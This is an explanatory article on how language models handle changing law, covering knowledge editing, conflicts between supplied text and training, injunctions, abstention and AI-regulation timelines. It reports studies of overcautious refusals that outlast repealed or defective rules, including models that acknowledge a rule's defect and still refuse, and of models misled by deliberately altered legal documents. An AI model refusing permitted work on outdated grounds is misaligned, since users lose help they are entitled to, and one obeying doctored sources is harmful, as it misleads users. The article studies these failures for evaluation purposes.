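Researchers who edit models count an edit as successful when the model is more likely to give the new answer than the old one. In law, this can build recency bias into the weights. A model perfectly edited to reflect the change to section 574b would apply the new rule even to emails sent before 2025. Wang and colleagues raise the same problem for Chinese law.

Erasing the old rule would also leave the model unable to deal with the auditor's mistake of March 2020, liabilities that a saving clause preserves, or a judgment that quotes the former wording. If a court annuls an amendment, the earlier text may come back into force. An update therefore has to add the new rule, with its dates and transitional provisions, and keep the old one.

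Adding a row to a database can record a change in the law. Training is better suited to skills that stay useful when the law changes, such as reading a transitional clause or searching by date, which Fan and colleagues trained LegalSearch-R1 to do.

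## When trained behaviour conflicts with new law

A model may follow an old rule even when it has learned the new one or has the new text in its prompt. Models also learn in training which requests to refuse, and they can keep refusing them after the laws behind those refusals are no longer in force.

### Ten questions on an Indian amendment

When a seller breaks a contract, a court can award the buyer money or order specific performance, which means the seller must carry out the deal. Indian judges used to have discretion over whether to order specific performance. The Specific Relief (Amendment) Act 2018 made it the normal remedy, with some exceptions. The act is old enough that the training data of 2026 models almost certainly covers it.

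In *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, John, Singh and Panachakel (2026) tested three consumer services on 60 disputes adapted from real cases. Fifty concerned established contract law and ten the amended statute. Each service had to give a verdict, cite a statute and rate its confidence from 1 to 10. The table shows how many verdicts each service got right and how many of its errors had a confidence rating of at least 9.

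| Service | Established law (50 cases) | Amended statute (10 cases) | Confident errors, all 60 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.2) | 46 | 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Perplexity | 40 | 6 | 9 of 14 |
| Meta AI | 36 | 5 | 19 of 19 |

Accuracy fell from 72–92% on established law to 50–70% on the amended statute. But with only ten cases, a score of seven is compatible with a true accuracy anywhere between about 35% and 93%. The drop may also reflect harder questions, since each service got only one more right on ten cases about damages and contract terms, where no reform was at issue, than on the amended statute. One of the ten amendment cases also tests the Contract Act of 1872, so the appendix labels it a control.

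Confident errors also occur with established law. Meta AI was highly confident in all 19 of its errors, and 14 of them concerned established law. John and colleagues accept that the prompt may have raised the confidence ratings, because it told each service to answer as a Supreme Court justice and give a definitive verdict.

Their explanation is "precedent overfitting", meaning that decades of judgments under the old rule outweigh the few texts that reflect the new one. This is plausible, but they did not test it. Perplexity searches the web and WhatsApp did not show which model Meta AI was running, so the results can't separate what a model learned from what it looked up.

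The two errors that John and colleagues describe in detail don't fit the explanation well. The amended act lets a buyer hire someone else and recover the cost, but only after giving the seller at least 30 days' written notice. Perplexity instead gave a seven-day period that does not exist. Meta AI relied on a 2022 Supreme Court ruling about which contracts the amendment covers, although the Court had recalled that ruling in late 2024. That answer was out of date, but it came from a single recent judgment. The recency bias that Huang and colleagues found in China also counts against the explanation.

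A model may also misunderstand a revision rather than prefer the old rule. In *LawShift*, Han, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested five systems that predict court judgments on 31 types of statutory revision, such as a wider scope, an extra condition or a different sentence. The systems were reliable when a revision should have left the outcome unchanged, but much worse when it should have changed the outcome. A program that ignored every revision would produce the same pattern. *TW-LegalBench* (2026) attributes the failures to outdated concepts from training. But all the systems did better when a revision was explicit than when it was implicit, which Han and colleagues take as a sign that the systems may be matching keywords.

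### When the supplied text contradicts memory

Retrieval works only if the model follows the text it receives over what it learned in training. On the French tax questions of FiscalQA Pro, models nearly always did. Earlier studies seemed to conflict on how common this is. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) contrasts a study in which models kept their trained answer about 47% of the time with one in which they accepted the new document about 96% of the time. The first study swapped a name in an existing passage, which left clues to the original answer, while the second used fluent new passages without such clues.

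Jeripity Venkata then asked five models 450 questions about facts such as who directed a film, and gave them a sentence with a false answer. When this sentence came before the question, Claude Sonnet 4.6 followed it 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models answered from memory before seeing the sentence, the figures fell to 85.1% and 84.0%. Models also followed the false sentence less often when the fact was well known. In this second condition, Llama 4 Maverick followed it 84.6% of the time for the most obscure subjects but only 53.8% for the most popular.

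The wording of the task had the largest effect. All five models followed the sentence almost every time when told to answer only from the document. When told to use their own knowledge, they followed it between 6% and 71% of the time, depending on the model.

These results suggest that the German tenant should paste the current section 574b into the chat before asking about the email, because a model that has already called the objection invalid may be less likely to follow the new text. The tenant should also tell the model that the supplied text decides the question, although this doesn't always work. In a test on Canadian court cases, Vals AI's *CaseLaw* found that models often relied on general knowledge instead of the document, despite instructions.

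Supplied text may have less influence on a model's answers about law than on its answers about film directors, because laws change. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that supplied text influences models least when the fact is disputed or changes over time. Jeripity Venkata found no independent effect from how often editors had revised a subject's entry in the Wikidata database, but the questions in that study were mostly about facts that stay the same.

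Adjusting the model's internals is not yet a dependable remedy. Researchers have identified attention heads (components that pass information between words) that steer the model towards either the supplied text or what it learned in training. But *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes work in which some heads changed roles when the conflict changed slightly, so adjusting a single head may not work reliably.

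### When the supplied text is wrong

A model that always follows the supplied text will also follow it when it is misleading. In *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026) tested this with 1,127 multiple-choice questions about how one EU act affects another, for example by repealing it or extending its validity. Models answered without documents, with the two genuine acts, and with versions of the acts that another model had altered to favour a wrong answer. The prompt warned that details might be incomplete or misleading. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the seven models.

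| Model | No documents | Genuine acts | Altered acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 70.5 | 97.5 | 14.0 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 62.6 | 92.5 | 13.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 50.1 | 86.1 | 20.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 46.7 | 68.0 | 31.8 |

Random guessing would score about 25%, so the alterations led most of the models to particular wrong answers rather than just confusing them. On more than half the questions, Gemini was right without documents and wrong with the altered ones. Even when only a fifth of the text had alterations, GPT-OSS 20B, a smaller model, scored 35.7%, compared with 53.9% without documents.

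One question is which rules governed catches of saithe and herring on 30 December 1983. A new regulation had replaced the saithe quotas, while herring stayed under an older one. The altered version adds the word "UNIFORM" to the title, inserts a clause that applies the regulation to all fishing voyages, and moves the herring provisions elsewhere, so the regulation appears to cover both fish.

A lawyer who had only that forged text might well give the same wrong answer. The test is therefore a harsh measure of legal judgement, but it shows that models follow an official-looking document even when it contradicts correct information from their training.

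Molfetta and colleagues also conclude that larger models are easier to mislead, but the evidence is mixed. Llama 3.1 8B resisted the altered acts best, but it also gained least from the genuine ones, so it may simply make less use of documents. The GPT-OSS models and Gemini ran with little reasoning, and more reasoning might have helped them notice inconsistencies.

The results do not clearly support the paper's claim that law is more exposed than medicine. GPT-OSS 120B still scored 54.8% with altered medical texts, but Gemini scored only 18.8%, and four smaller models did worse in medicine than in law.

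An old copy of a statute can be just as coherent and official-looking as the current one. A general instruction to trust documents helps a model apply an amendment, but it also makes the model more likely to apply superseded wording if the search returns it. A general instruction to be sceptical reduces that risk but makes the model more likely to disregard a real amendment. Filtering search results by date makes either instruction less risky.

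### How a usage policy becomes a refusal

AI developers write usage policies that list what their models should not help with. To apply a policy, they typically collect example requests, label them as allowed or forbidden, and train the model to answer the allowed ones and decline the rest. The trained weights don't record which statute was behind a refusal. Suppose a 2023 policy forbids help with illegal drugs, and labellers mark every request about growing cannabis as forbidden. If a country then legalises home growing, the labels and the trained refusals stay the same.

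Many products also have a classifier, a separate model that screens requests and answers. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) explains that a traditional classifier learns what the policy allows from thousands of labelled examples, without being given the policy itself. It must therefore be retrained when the policy changes.

OpenAI now teaches its main reasoning models the policies themselves and trains them to reason about how those policies apply, a method it calls deliberative alignment. This gives a model a better chance of recognising an exception. But the model still learns the policy in training, so what it learned can go out of date.

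### One act that permits and one that forbids

On 1 April 2024, Germany's Consumer Cannabis Act (Konsumcannabisgesetz) made it lawful for adults to grow up to three cannabis plants at home for their own use. If an adult in Berlin asked in May 2024 why their cannabis plant's leaves were turning yellow, a model that refused on the grounds that growing cannabis is a crime would be applying outdated law and refusing unnecessarily. It would have a better reason to refuse if the user had ten plants or planned to sell the harvest, neither of which the act allows.

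A developer might also have a model refuse such requests because cannabis can damage health. That reason still applies after the act, and no law requires a chatbot to explain how to grow a plant just because growing it is legal. The model should then cite the health risk when it refuses, and not tell the user that the plant is illegal.

The law on intimate deepfakes, which are realistic fake sexual images of real people, has changed in the opposite direction. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act of 19 May 2025 made it a federal crime, under certain conditions, to publish such an image of an identifiable person without consent. The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created offences in England and Wales of making such an image of an adult without consent, or asking someone else to make one.

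On 18 May 2025, the day before the American act became law, a model might have refused to create a fake nude of a user's colleague because the image would humiliate the colleague. That model did not need to change the next day, because the harm is the same in both countries, with or without a statute. A model that refused only illegal requests would have needed an update, and the right update would have depended on the country, since the American act punishes publication and the British one also covers creation.

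The new law matters more for what the model tells victims. The American act also requires platforms to remove these images within 48 hours of a valid request, and gave them until May 2026 to set up a process. A model whose knowledge predates the act might tell a victim that federal law provides no such process. A model that reacts to the words "fake nude" might refuse to help write the request.

### Refusals based on law and on harm

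The reason a model gives for refusing may not be what caused the refusal. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) sorts refusals by the reason given, such as ethics or the developer's policy. In an example from *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), a user asks in French how to exploit gaps in intellectual property law without incurring penalties. The model replies that it cannot encourage illegal practices, although using a genuine gap in the law is legal.

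In *Blind Refusal*, Pattison, Manuali and Lazar (2026) tested whether models consider if a rule deserves to be followed. They used a language model to write 1,290 requests for help with evading rules, then sent them to 18 model configurations from seven families. Most of the rules had an obvious defect, such as being obsolete or having been made by a body without the authority to do so. The models refused or gave no usable help in 75.4% of the cases with defective rules, and in 59.6% of those where helping required no dangerous knowledge.

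In more than half of these refusals, the model discussed the defect and still declined to help. A model might likewise acknowledge that a law has changed and keep refusing. The comparison is imperfect because users in the study wanted to break rules that were still in place, whereas after a repeal there is no rule left to break.

The study also tried to separate refusals that cite a harm apart from breaking the rule from those based only on the rule. Its grading model found such a harm in about 70% of refusals, but human reviewers found fewer, so the true share is uncertain. Pattison and colleagues varied whether the requested conduct was legal, but their main results do not compare requests for legal and illegal conduct.

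Making models generally more permissive would not solve the problem. Grok 4 helped with 58.0% of the requests to evade defective rules, the highest rate in the study, but also with 33.5% of the requests to evade sound ones. Loosening a model in this way might help the grower in Berlin, but would also make the model more likely to produce the fake nude.

### Reading the policy at the time of use

Developers can instead give a model the policy each time it makes a decision. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of open-weight models released in October 2025, works this way. It takes a written policy and a piece of content, and returns a verdict with its reasoning. With such a model, a developer could have deleted a ban on cannabis-growing advice from the policy on the day the German act took effect, without retraining the model.

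The models don't always apply the policy correctly. In OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025), items were judged under several policies at once, and the larger model got every verdict right for 46.3% of them, compared with 32.5% for the general model it is based on. If there were five policies and the errors were independent, 46.3% would correspond to about 86% accuracy on each. OpenAI adds that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good examples can be more accurate, and that reasoning through a policy takes more time and computing power.

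Deleting a rule from the written policy may also fail to change the verdict. *LPG* (2026) took content that broke a policy and removed only the rules that the content broke, so that the correct verdict became "safe". Qwen3-4B, a small general model, changed its verdict to "safe" in 64% of cases, and its reasoning version in 82%. DynaGuard-8B, which is specialised for this kind of work, did so in only 36%, apparently because its training had led it to classify some content as unsafe regardless of the policy it was given. This is the closest of these experiments to a repeal, although it changed a company's policy rather than a law.

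Image filters have a similar problem. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) notes that researchers typically train and test them under one fixed policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests systems on the same image under policies that require opposite verdicts, including for regulated goods. In some of its examples involving violence, existing systems used a generic "unsafe" category instead of following the policy.

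The wording of the policy also matters. When the law changes, a ban on "advice on growing cannabis" is easy to find and delete. A policy that bans "help with illegal activity" needs no editing, but the model needs current information about the law in the user's country to apply it correctly. If that information is out of date, the model will still refuse the grower in Berlin, even though the policy is current. A policy could avoid this by stating the relevant law with its country and dates, but someone would have to keep that text up to date.

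OpenAI recommends gpt-oss-safeguard for classifying content, not for talking to users. An updated classifier may let the question about yellow leaves through, but the chat model behind it may still refuse because of its own training. The developer would then also have to update the chat model or state the new rule in its system prompt.

### What tests of over-refusal measure

None of the over-refusal tests discussed here isolates the effect of a change in the law. The widely used *OR-Bench* (2024) counts a refusal as excessive if the model could have given a safe and helpful answer. This criterion does not include whether the conduct is legal where the user lives.

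Some newer tests that appear to vary the law vary something else. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) took harmless prompts that look dangerous and added a claim that the request came from a supreme court. With this claim, Llama 3.1 8B refused 61% of the German prompts on illegal activity, up from 33%. The study changed the language and the user's claimed role, but not the law. An earlier version, *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Object More* (2026), leaves other legal systems to future work. The result still matters for the grower in Berlin, because explaining the legal background to a small model may make it more likely to refuse.

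*RefusalBench* (2026) compares models by jurisdiction, but the term refers to the developer's home region, not the law that applies to the user. It found no significant difference between American and Asian developers in how often their models refused harmless biology questions, but its sample of 19 models was too small to rule out a moderate difference.

A proper test would keep the request and its possible harm the same and change only the law. Researchers could ask about growing three plants in Germany in March and May 2024, and ask the same about France, where the ban remained. If *R* is the share of requests that a model refuses, the effect of the German reform is

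(*R*<sub>Germany, March</sub> − *R*<sub>Germany, May</sub>) − (*R*<sub>France, March</sub> − *R*<sub>France, May</sub>)

If German refusals fell from 80% to 50% and French ones from 80% to 75%, the effect would be 25 percentage points. The researchers should also ask each model separately whether growing the plants was legal on each date. If a model answers correctly but still refuses on legal grounds, its refusal has outlasted the law, while a model that answers wrongly may never have learned of the reform.

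## Enjoined statutes, pending appeals and conflicting courts

Germany's cannabis reform took effect on a known date and applied to everyone in the country. When someone challenges a law in court, its status can be much harder to state. Officials may be able to enforce it in one school district but not in the next, and an appeal can reverse that within weeks. The wording in the official code usually stays the same, so a search that filters by date won't show that the law's status has changed.

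### Between in force and repealed

American law has several states of this kind, and more than one can apply at once.

| Status | What it means |
|---|---|
| Enacted but not commenced | The legislature has adopted the law, but nobody has to follow it yet |
| Stayed | A court has suspended a rule, order or judgment, often until an appeal ends |
| Enjoined | A court has ordered particular officials not to enforce the law, sometimes only against particular people |
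| Vacated | A court has set aside a regulation or judgment, which has no effect unless a higher court restores it |
| Held invalid but not repealed | The text is still in the code, but courts bound by the ruling will not apply it |
| Under appeal | A higher court is reviewing a ruling, which normally keeps its effect in the meantime |
| Subject to a circuit split | Federal appeals courts disagree, and each one binds only the federal courts in its own region |

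These terms are easy to confuse when one court suspends another's order. In June 2026 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, stayed an injunction against a Texas law that makes app stores verify users' ages, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Unblocks Texas App Age-Check Law During Appeal*. Texas could therefore enforce the law during the appeal. A model's summary that read "court pauses age-check law" would give app stores the false impression that Texas could not enforce it.

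Courts in different regions can also reach different results on similar laws. MediaPost's *Court Preserves Block On Ohio Social Media Law, For Now* (2026) reports that in August an appeals court kept Ohio from enforcing a law that requires parental consent before children under 16 open social media accounts. In October the Eleventh Circuit rejected a challenge to Georgia's social media restrictions for the same age group, according to Reason's *Eleventh Circuit Rejects Netchoice's Challenge to Georgia Law Restricting Under-16-Year-Old Social Media* (2026). The laws differ and the Ohio ruling is provisional, so this is not a clean circuit split. But a platform may still have to treat a 15-year-old in Atlanta differently from one in Columbus.

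### Who an injunction protects

In 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop recognising some babies born in the United States as citizens. The order covered babies whose mothers were in the country unlawfully or only temporarily, and whose fathers were neither citizens nor permanent residents. Three federal trial courts blocked it for everyone. In *Trump v. CASA, Inc* (2025), the Supreme Court held by six votes to three that such universal injunctions probably exceed the power Congress has given the courts. It limited each injunction to what would give the plaintiffs complete relief, but did not decide whether the order was constitutional.

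The Court used the example of a pregnant plaintiff, who has complete relief if officials cannot apply the order to her child. Protecting other people's children would not make her relief more complete. Suppose two women in the same circumstances give birth in the same hospital on the same day, and only one has sued. Officials must treat the plaintiff's baby as a citizen but can apply the president's order to the other baby, unless another court order protects that child. A model cannot answer either mother correctly from the text of the president's order alone, because the answer also depends on whether she is a party to a lawsuit.

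The decision left several ways for an order to protect people beyond the named plaintiffs. An injunction can benefit outsiders incidentally, as when a court orders someone to turn down loud music and the whole street becomes quieter. Plaintiffs can bring a class action on behalf of everyone in the same position. The Court also left open whether judges may set aside a federal regulation for everyone under the Administrative Procedure Act, the statute that governs how agencies make rules. A model therefore needs the text of the order itself to determine whom it covers.

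### Whether courts delete statutes

Mitchell (2018) argues in *The Writ-of-Erasure Fallacy* that American federal courts have no power to "strike down" a statute, though journalists and judges often say they do. A court can decline to apply a statute in the case before it and can order officials not to enforce it, but the statute remains law until the legislature repeals it. Mitchell compares an injunction to a president's instruction not to enforce a law, which a later president can withdraw.

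Mitchell argues, in the most disputed part of this view, that once a court lifts an injunction against a statute, officials can penalise people who broke the statute while it was blocked. Those people might respond that the time limit for prosecution has passed, or that it would be unfair to punish someone who relied on a court's ruling, but they would have no automatic immunity. If this is right, a model's advice that a business can ignore a law because a court has blocked it is risky, even when the court has in fact blocked it.

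Some judges and scholars accept Mitchell's description. Lindley, in *Remedial Limits, Constitutional Adjudications, and the Balance of Powers*, agrees that judges can only refuse to enforce an unconstitutional law, and perhaps stop officials from enforcing it. The Fifth Circuit cited Mitchell in a case about a Houston ordinance on who may collect signatures for petitions. The Supreme Court had ruled in 1999 that Colorado could not limit this work to registered voters, but Houston's similar rule stayed in the city's code for nearly twenty years. The court let two people challenge the "zombie" rule although the city said it could not enforce it, according to The Volokh Conspiracy, a blog by law professors. A model using only the city's code would have advised an unregistered volunteer not to collect signatures.

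Others think Mitchell separates the roles of courts and legislatures too sharply. *Judicial Amendment of Statutes* (Fish, 2016) argues that courts in effect rewrite unconstitutional statutes by deleting or adding words, so a statute's full text includes the opinions that changed it. Fish agrees that only a legislature can alter the words printed in the code, so the disagreement is partly about what counts as the statute. On either view, someone who reads only the code gets an incomplete account of the law.

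The Supreme Court has not consistently followed Mitchell's view either. In *Moore v. Harper* (2023), the majority treated a state court's judgment as changing which North Carolina election statutes were in operation. Justice Thomas objected that a judgment decides the rights of the parties and does not act on a statute. A post on The Volokh Conspiracy argues that Thomas was right and that Chief Justice Roberts committed the erasure fallacy.

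Later penalties also raise a practical objection, because an injunction would offer much less protection if people who relied on it could still be prosecuted. In *Edgar v. MITE Corp.* (1982), two justices disagreed on this question and the Court did not decide it. A model should therefore present the risk of later penalties as unresolved.

Mitchell argues more convincingly that a dormant statute can revive. In 1918 Congress provided for a minimum wage for women in the District of Columbia, and in 1923 the Supreme Court held it unconstitutional. Congress never repealed the act. When the Court overruled that decision in 1937, the attorney general advised that the act had remained on the statute books, so officials could enforce it again without a new vote in Congress. If editors had deleted the act from a database in 1923, the database would have lacked its text when it became enforceable again.

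### Two schools under one Texas law

A Texas law of 2025, Senate Bill 10 (S.B. 10), requires public schools to display donated posters of the Ten Commandments in every classroom. It took effect on 1 September 2025. The Supreme Court had held a nearly identical Kentucky law unconstitutional in *Stone v. Graham* (1980), and families in Texas sued. The main steps since then appear in the families' *Joint Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (2026), which asks the Supreme Court to hear the case, and in ACLU of Texas' *Legal Challenges to Texas' Ten Commandments Law, SB 10* (2026):

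- **20 August 2025:** A federal judge barred 11 school districts, including Plano, from displaying the posters.
- **18 November 2025:** A second judge ordered 14 other districts, including Comal, to remove their posters by 1 December.
- **21 April 2026:** The full Fifth Circuit upheld the law and vacated the first injunction.
- **29 May 2026:** The Fifth Circuit ended the second injunction.
- **17 August 2026:** The families asked the Supreme Court to review both decisions.

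Suppose a principal in Plano and another in Comal each have a suitable donated poster and ask whether to put it up.

| Date of the question | Plano | Comal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 October 2025 | No, the first injunction forbids it | Yes, S.B. 10 requires it and no injunction covers Comal |
| 20 May 2026 | Yes, the first injunction has ended | No, the second injunction still forbids it |
| 5 December 2026 | Yes | Yes |

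The answers for the two schools swapped between October and May, although the legislature had not amended S.B. 10. The table uses 20 May because an appeals court's decision ordinarily takes formal effect about three weeks after the judgment. The Fifth Circuit upheld the law in April but did not end Comal's injunction until 29 May, in *Cribbs Ringer v. Comal Independent School District* (2026). On 20 May, the Comal principal would have breached a court order by following a model's answer based only on the April ruling.

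To get these answers from a database, a program must check that the statute was in force that day and that no active injunction covers the person asking. The database therefore needs a start date, an end date and a list of the people or districts covered for each injunction. A headline such as "judge blocks Ten Commandments law" gives none of these details, and the two injunctions covered only 25 of more than 1,000 Texas districts. De Martim argues that a search system should return any recorded suspension or ruling of invalidity together with the text it affects. For S.B. 10, it would also have to return the list of districts covered by the injunctions.

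The Comal answer for October 2025 needs a further warning because the district could have argued that *Stone* made the law unenforceable, though doing so would have been risky. Edison (2025) reports in *Galveston ISD ordered to display Ten Commandments in classrooms* that Texas sued Galveston's school district and two others for not complying, and that a court later ordered Galveston to display the posters.

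The current answers are also provisional. Edison (2026), in *Texas can require Ten Commandments in classrooms, court says*, reports that the Fifth Circuit split nine to eight. The majority held that *Stone* is no longer good law, while the families reply that only the Supreme Court can overrule its own decisions. A class action that could protect pupils in most other Texas districts is still pending.

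Schneider (2026) reported on 24 November, in *Supreme Court likely to wait until next year to decide*, that the justices would probably not decide before 2027 whether to hear the case. Texas's attorney general-elect, Nathan Johnson, has said he would not defend S.B. 10, but that does not repeal the law or release schools from it. On Mitchell's reasoning, a later attorney general could enforce it again even if Johnson did not.

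### Answering a question about unsettled law

For most users, the best answer gives the current status, its date and what it means for them. In May 2026, a useful answer for the Comal principal could have been that the November injunction still barred the posters, although the appeals court had upheld the law in April. The principal could check both facts and would know when the answer might go out of date. "Upheld on appeal, further review possible" would also have been accurate, but the principal would not have known from it what to do. To give the useful answer, the model has to get the name of the school's district from the principal.

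Setting out the majority and minority rules makes sense when no court with authority over the user has decided the question. A lawyer preparing the first challenge to a poster law in another region would want the reasoning on both sides. Where such a court has ruled, counting how other courts have decided is misleading. For example, a federal trial court in Georgia has to follow the Eleventh Circuit even if every other appeals court disagrees.

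Predictions are more controversial, but lawyers make them every day. In 1897 the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes described law as prophecies of what courts will do. A company deciding whether to spend a year building an age-check system needs to know how likely the law is to survive. The model should give a probability and state it separately from the present rule. The poster cases show how hard it can be to forecast rulings. Thomsen, in *Fifth Circuit OKs Texas Ten Commandments Classroom Law*, notes that three Fifth Circuit judges had found Louisiana's similar law unconstitutional before the full court took up the case.

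It makes sense to advise a business to comply with a blocked law in case a court revives it, if compliance is easy, such as keeping extra records. It is poor advice if compliance means giving up free speech or medical treatment for years to avoid a penalty that may never come. Complying can also carry its own legal risk. In October 2025, Comal risked a lawsuit from the state if it didn't put up the posters and one from families if it did. In Plano, obeying S.B. 10 would have breached the injunction.

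A model should abstain from saying whether an order is in force when it cannot establish the order's status, for example because it has no search tool and the case was still open at its training cutoff. A bare refusal doesn't help a school principal with a deadline, so the model should still give the parts of the answer that are certain, name the order whose status is unknown, and suggest checking the court's docket or asking the district's lawyer.

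### Acting on unsettled law

An AI agent that carries out tasks has less room for qualifications. Suppose Comal uses one to schedule maintenance, including putting up and removing posters. The agent can describe two competing rules to a person, but its work order can follow only one. An accurate status report prevents a mistake only if someone reads it before the staff arrive. An agent that applied the majority rule nationwide would break the law wherever a court had adopted the minority rule.

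People bound by an injunction must generally obey it until a court lifts it, even if they expect to win on appeal. Plano officials who correctly predicted in March 2026 that the Fifth Circuit would uphold S.B. 10 could still have been punished for contempt if they had put up the posters before the injunction was lifted.

An agent has more reason to be cautious when it acts than when it gives advice, provided that caution means taking the step that is easiest to undo. For instance, it could keep the posters in storage and ask the district's lawyer. But doing nothing is not always safe. Comal had to remove its posters by 1 December 2025, and an agent that abstained would have left them up in breach of the order. An agent that abstains should therefore alert a person while there is still time to act. An agent should also recheck the legal status just before it acts, because an order can change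 after the agent plans the task.

### Whether models recognise missing authority

These recommendations assume that a model can tell when it lacks the right authority. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) tested this with CaseHOLD, a set of passages from American judicial opinions. Each passage cites a case but leaves out what that case decided, and the model has to choose the missing holding from five options. Demir added "none of these" as a sixth option and made it the right answer in 1,670 of the 5,314 items by replacing the correct holding with a similar one from another case.

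The test included six ordinary language models and four decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text. The table shows both kinds of error, in percent, for six of the ten models.

| Model | Type | Chose a holding when none was right | Chose "none" when a holding was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Language model | 37.8 | 4.2 |
| GPT-6 Luna | Language model | 67.1 | 2.8 |
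| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Language model | 81.1 | 2.6 |
| Jev 1.14 | Decision model | 30.1 | 26.2 |
| d1-ultra | Decision model | 41.0 | 9.5 |
| pplx-decider v1.2 | Decision model | 56.5 | 1.8 |

Jev made the fewest wrong choices of the ten, but it also rejected about a quarter of the correct holdings. A model can get a low score in the first column just by abstaining often. Before training on this task, the small model Qwen3-8B chose a wrong holding in only 21.8% of the altered items but rejected 58.1% of the correct ones. Gemini had the highest overall accuracy in the test with the sixth option, at 78.4%.

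Demir accepted Gemini's answer only when pplx-decider agreed, and sent the other items to a person for review. This cut wrong citations from 18.4% to 9.4% of items but raised unnecessary reviews from 3.0% to 12.7%. The second model added only about 1% to the cost. On these figures, using both models is worthwhile if a wrong citation does at least 10% more harm than an unnecessary review.

Demir used mostly cheap models and kept their reasoning to a minimum, so the results don't show how the strongest models would perform. The test also covers only one kind of missing authority. A model that detects a mismatched holding may still fail to detect that a court has overruled a case or blocked a statute.

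Other studies give more reasons not to rely on a model's own confidence. On AbstentionBench, a collection of twenty datasets cited by Demir, extra training in reasoning sometimes made models worse at abstaining. In another study Demir cites, most models wrote legal arguments even when told to stop if the facts gave no basis for one. The consumer services that answered questions on India's contract reform were also highly confident in many of their wrong answers. A safer system would abstain whenever it cannot find a recent court record for a challenged law, however confident the model is.

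Where a model's probabilities are well calibrated, so that answers it rates at 80% are right about 80% of the time, they can help decide when to refer a question to a lawyer. If a wrong answer costs *k* times as much as a referral, the model should answer only when its probability *p* of being right satisfies

*p* > 1 − 1/*k*

If wrong advice is five times as bad as a referral, the model needs to be more than 80% sure before advising. If a wrong action is 100 times as bad, the model needs to be more than 99% sure before acting. These ratios are only illustrations, and Demir knows of no measured figure for legal research. When Demir counted a wrong citation as ten times as bad as an unnecessary review, the best policy for most pairs of models was to send more than half the items to a person. An agent held to the 99% standard would probably have to refer even more of its unsettled legal questions.

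## What models get wrong about AI regulation

Laws about AI are hard for a language model to get right. Many are newer than its training data, and lawmakers have postponed or replaced some before they applied. Training data can also include the many texts written about proposals that later changed or failed.

### Drafts, delays and old headlines

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risk they pose. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its provisions take effect in stages over three years. Many of its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, and were due to take effect on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, published on 19 November 2025, proposed amending the act before those duties took effect.

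The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) shows how the text kept changing. Parliament adopted amendments on 26 March 2026, then replaced them on 16 June with a version it had agreed with the member states. The final regulation entered into force on 27 July (*EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, by the law firm White & Case), six days before the original deadline.

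For eight months, lawyers and consultants explained texts that never became law. FoxxeLabs' *Digital Omnibus Could Push EU AI Act High-Risk Compliance to December 2027* reported that the draft tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of technical standards. The final regulation has fixed dates instead. A model trained on the draft might give December 2027 as the deadline, which is right for many systems, but wrongly add that the duties could start sooner if the standards are ready.

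Official documents can mislead too. Drafts of the omnibus from the Council of the EU state that all the AI Act's rules will apply by 2 August 2027, but this describes the act before the amendment, which moved some of the rules to 2028. A search tool could easily return this as the new timetable.

Some web pages also give outdated details about Colorado's law. The state repealed and replaced its AI Act on 14 May 2026, as LawFuel's *Colorado’s AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado’s AI Act* (2026) reports. More than three weeks later, Tech Times' headline *Colorado's AI Law Takes Effect June 30* (2026) still gave the old law's start date. AI Law Tracker, a website that lists compliance deadlines, shows the new law's start date beside the repealed bill's number.

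Drafts of a law and commentary on it probably affect what models learn, but no published experiment appears to measure how much they matter compared with the final text.

### The position on 5 December 2026

The table tracks the main measures from announcement to the present. The last column is inferred from the dates, not from tests of models.

| Measure | What was announced | What changed | Position now | Likely error (inferred) |
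|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: high-risk systems | Duties from 2 August 2026, or 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products | The omnibus postponed both dates | Duties start on 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 | The first group of duties already applies |
| EU AI Act: banned practices | Eight bans from 2 February 2025 | The omnibus added two, on AI that generates non-consensual sexual images or child sexual abuse material | The new bans have applied since 2 December 2026 | There are only eight bans |
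| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Duties from 2 August 2025, Commission fines from 2 August 2026 | The omnibus left these dates alone | The Commission can enforce the duties | The omnibus delayed enforcement |
| US Executive Order 14110 | President Biden signed it on 30 October 2023 | President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025 | No longer in force | Developers must still report large training runs under it |
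| Colorado AI Act (SB 24-205) | Enacted in May 2024, to start on 1 February 2026 | Lawmakers moved the start to 30 June 2026, then replaced the act with SB 26-189 | The replacement starts on 1 January 2027 | The old act applies, from either old date |
| California SB 1047 | The legislature passed it in August 2024 | The governor vetoed it on 29 September 2024 | Never became law | It is pending or in force |
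| California SB 53 | The governor signed it on 29 September 2025 | It took effect on 1 January 2026 | In force | California has no safety law for the most advanced models |
| New York RAISE Act | The legislature passed it in June 2025 | The governor signed it in December 2025, after agreeing amendments | Starts on 1 January 2027 | It is only a bill, or the original, higher fines apply |
| Federal action against state AI laws | In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing many of them | The Senate removed the ban in July, and in December Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court | The order did not repeal any state law | Federal law has cancelled the state laws |

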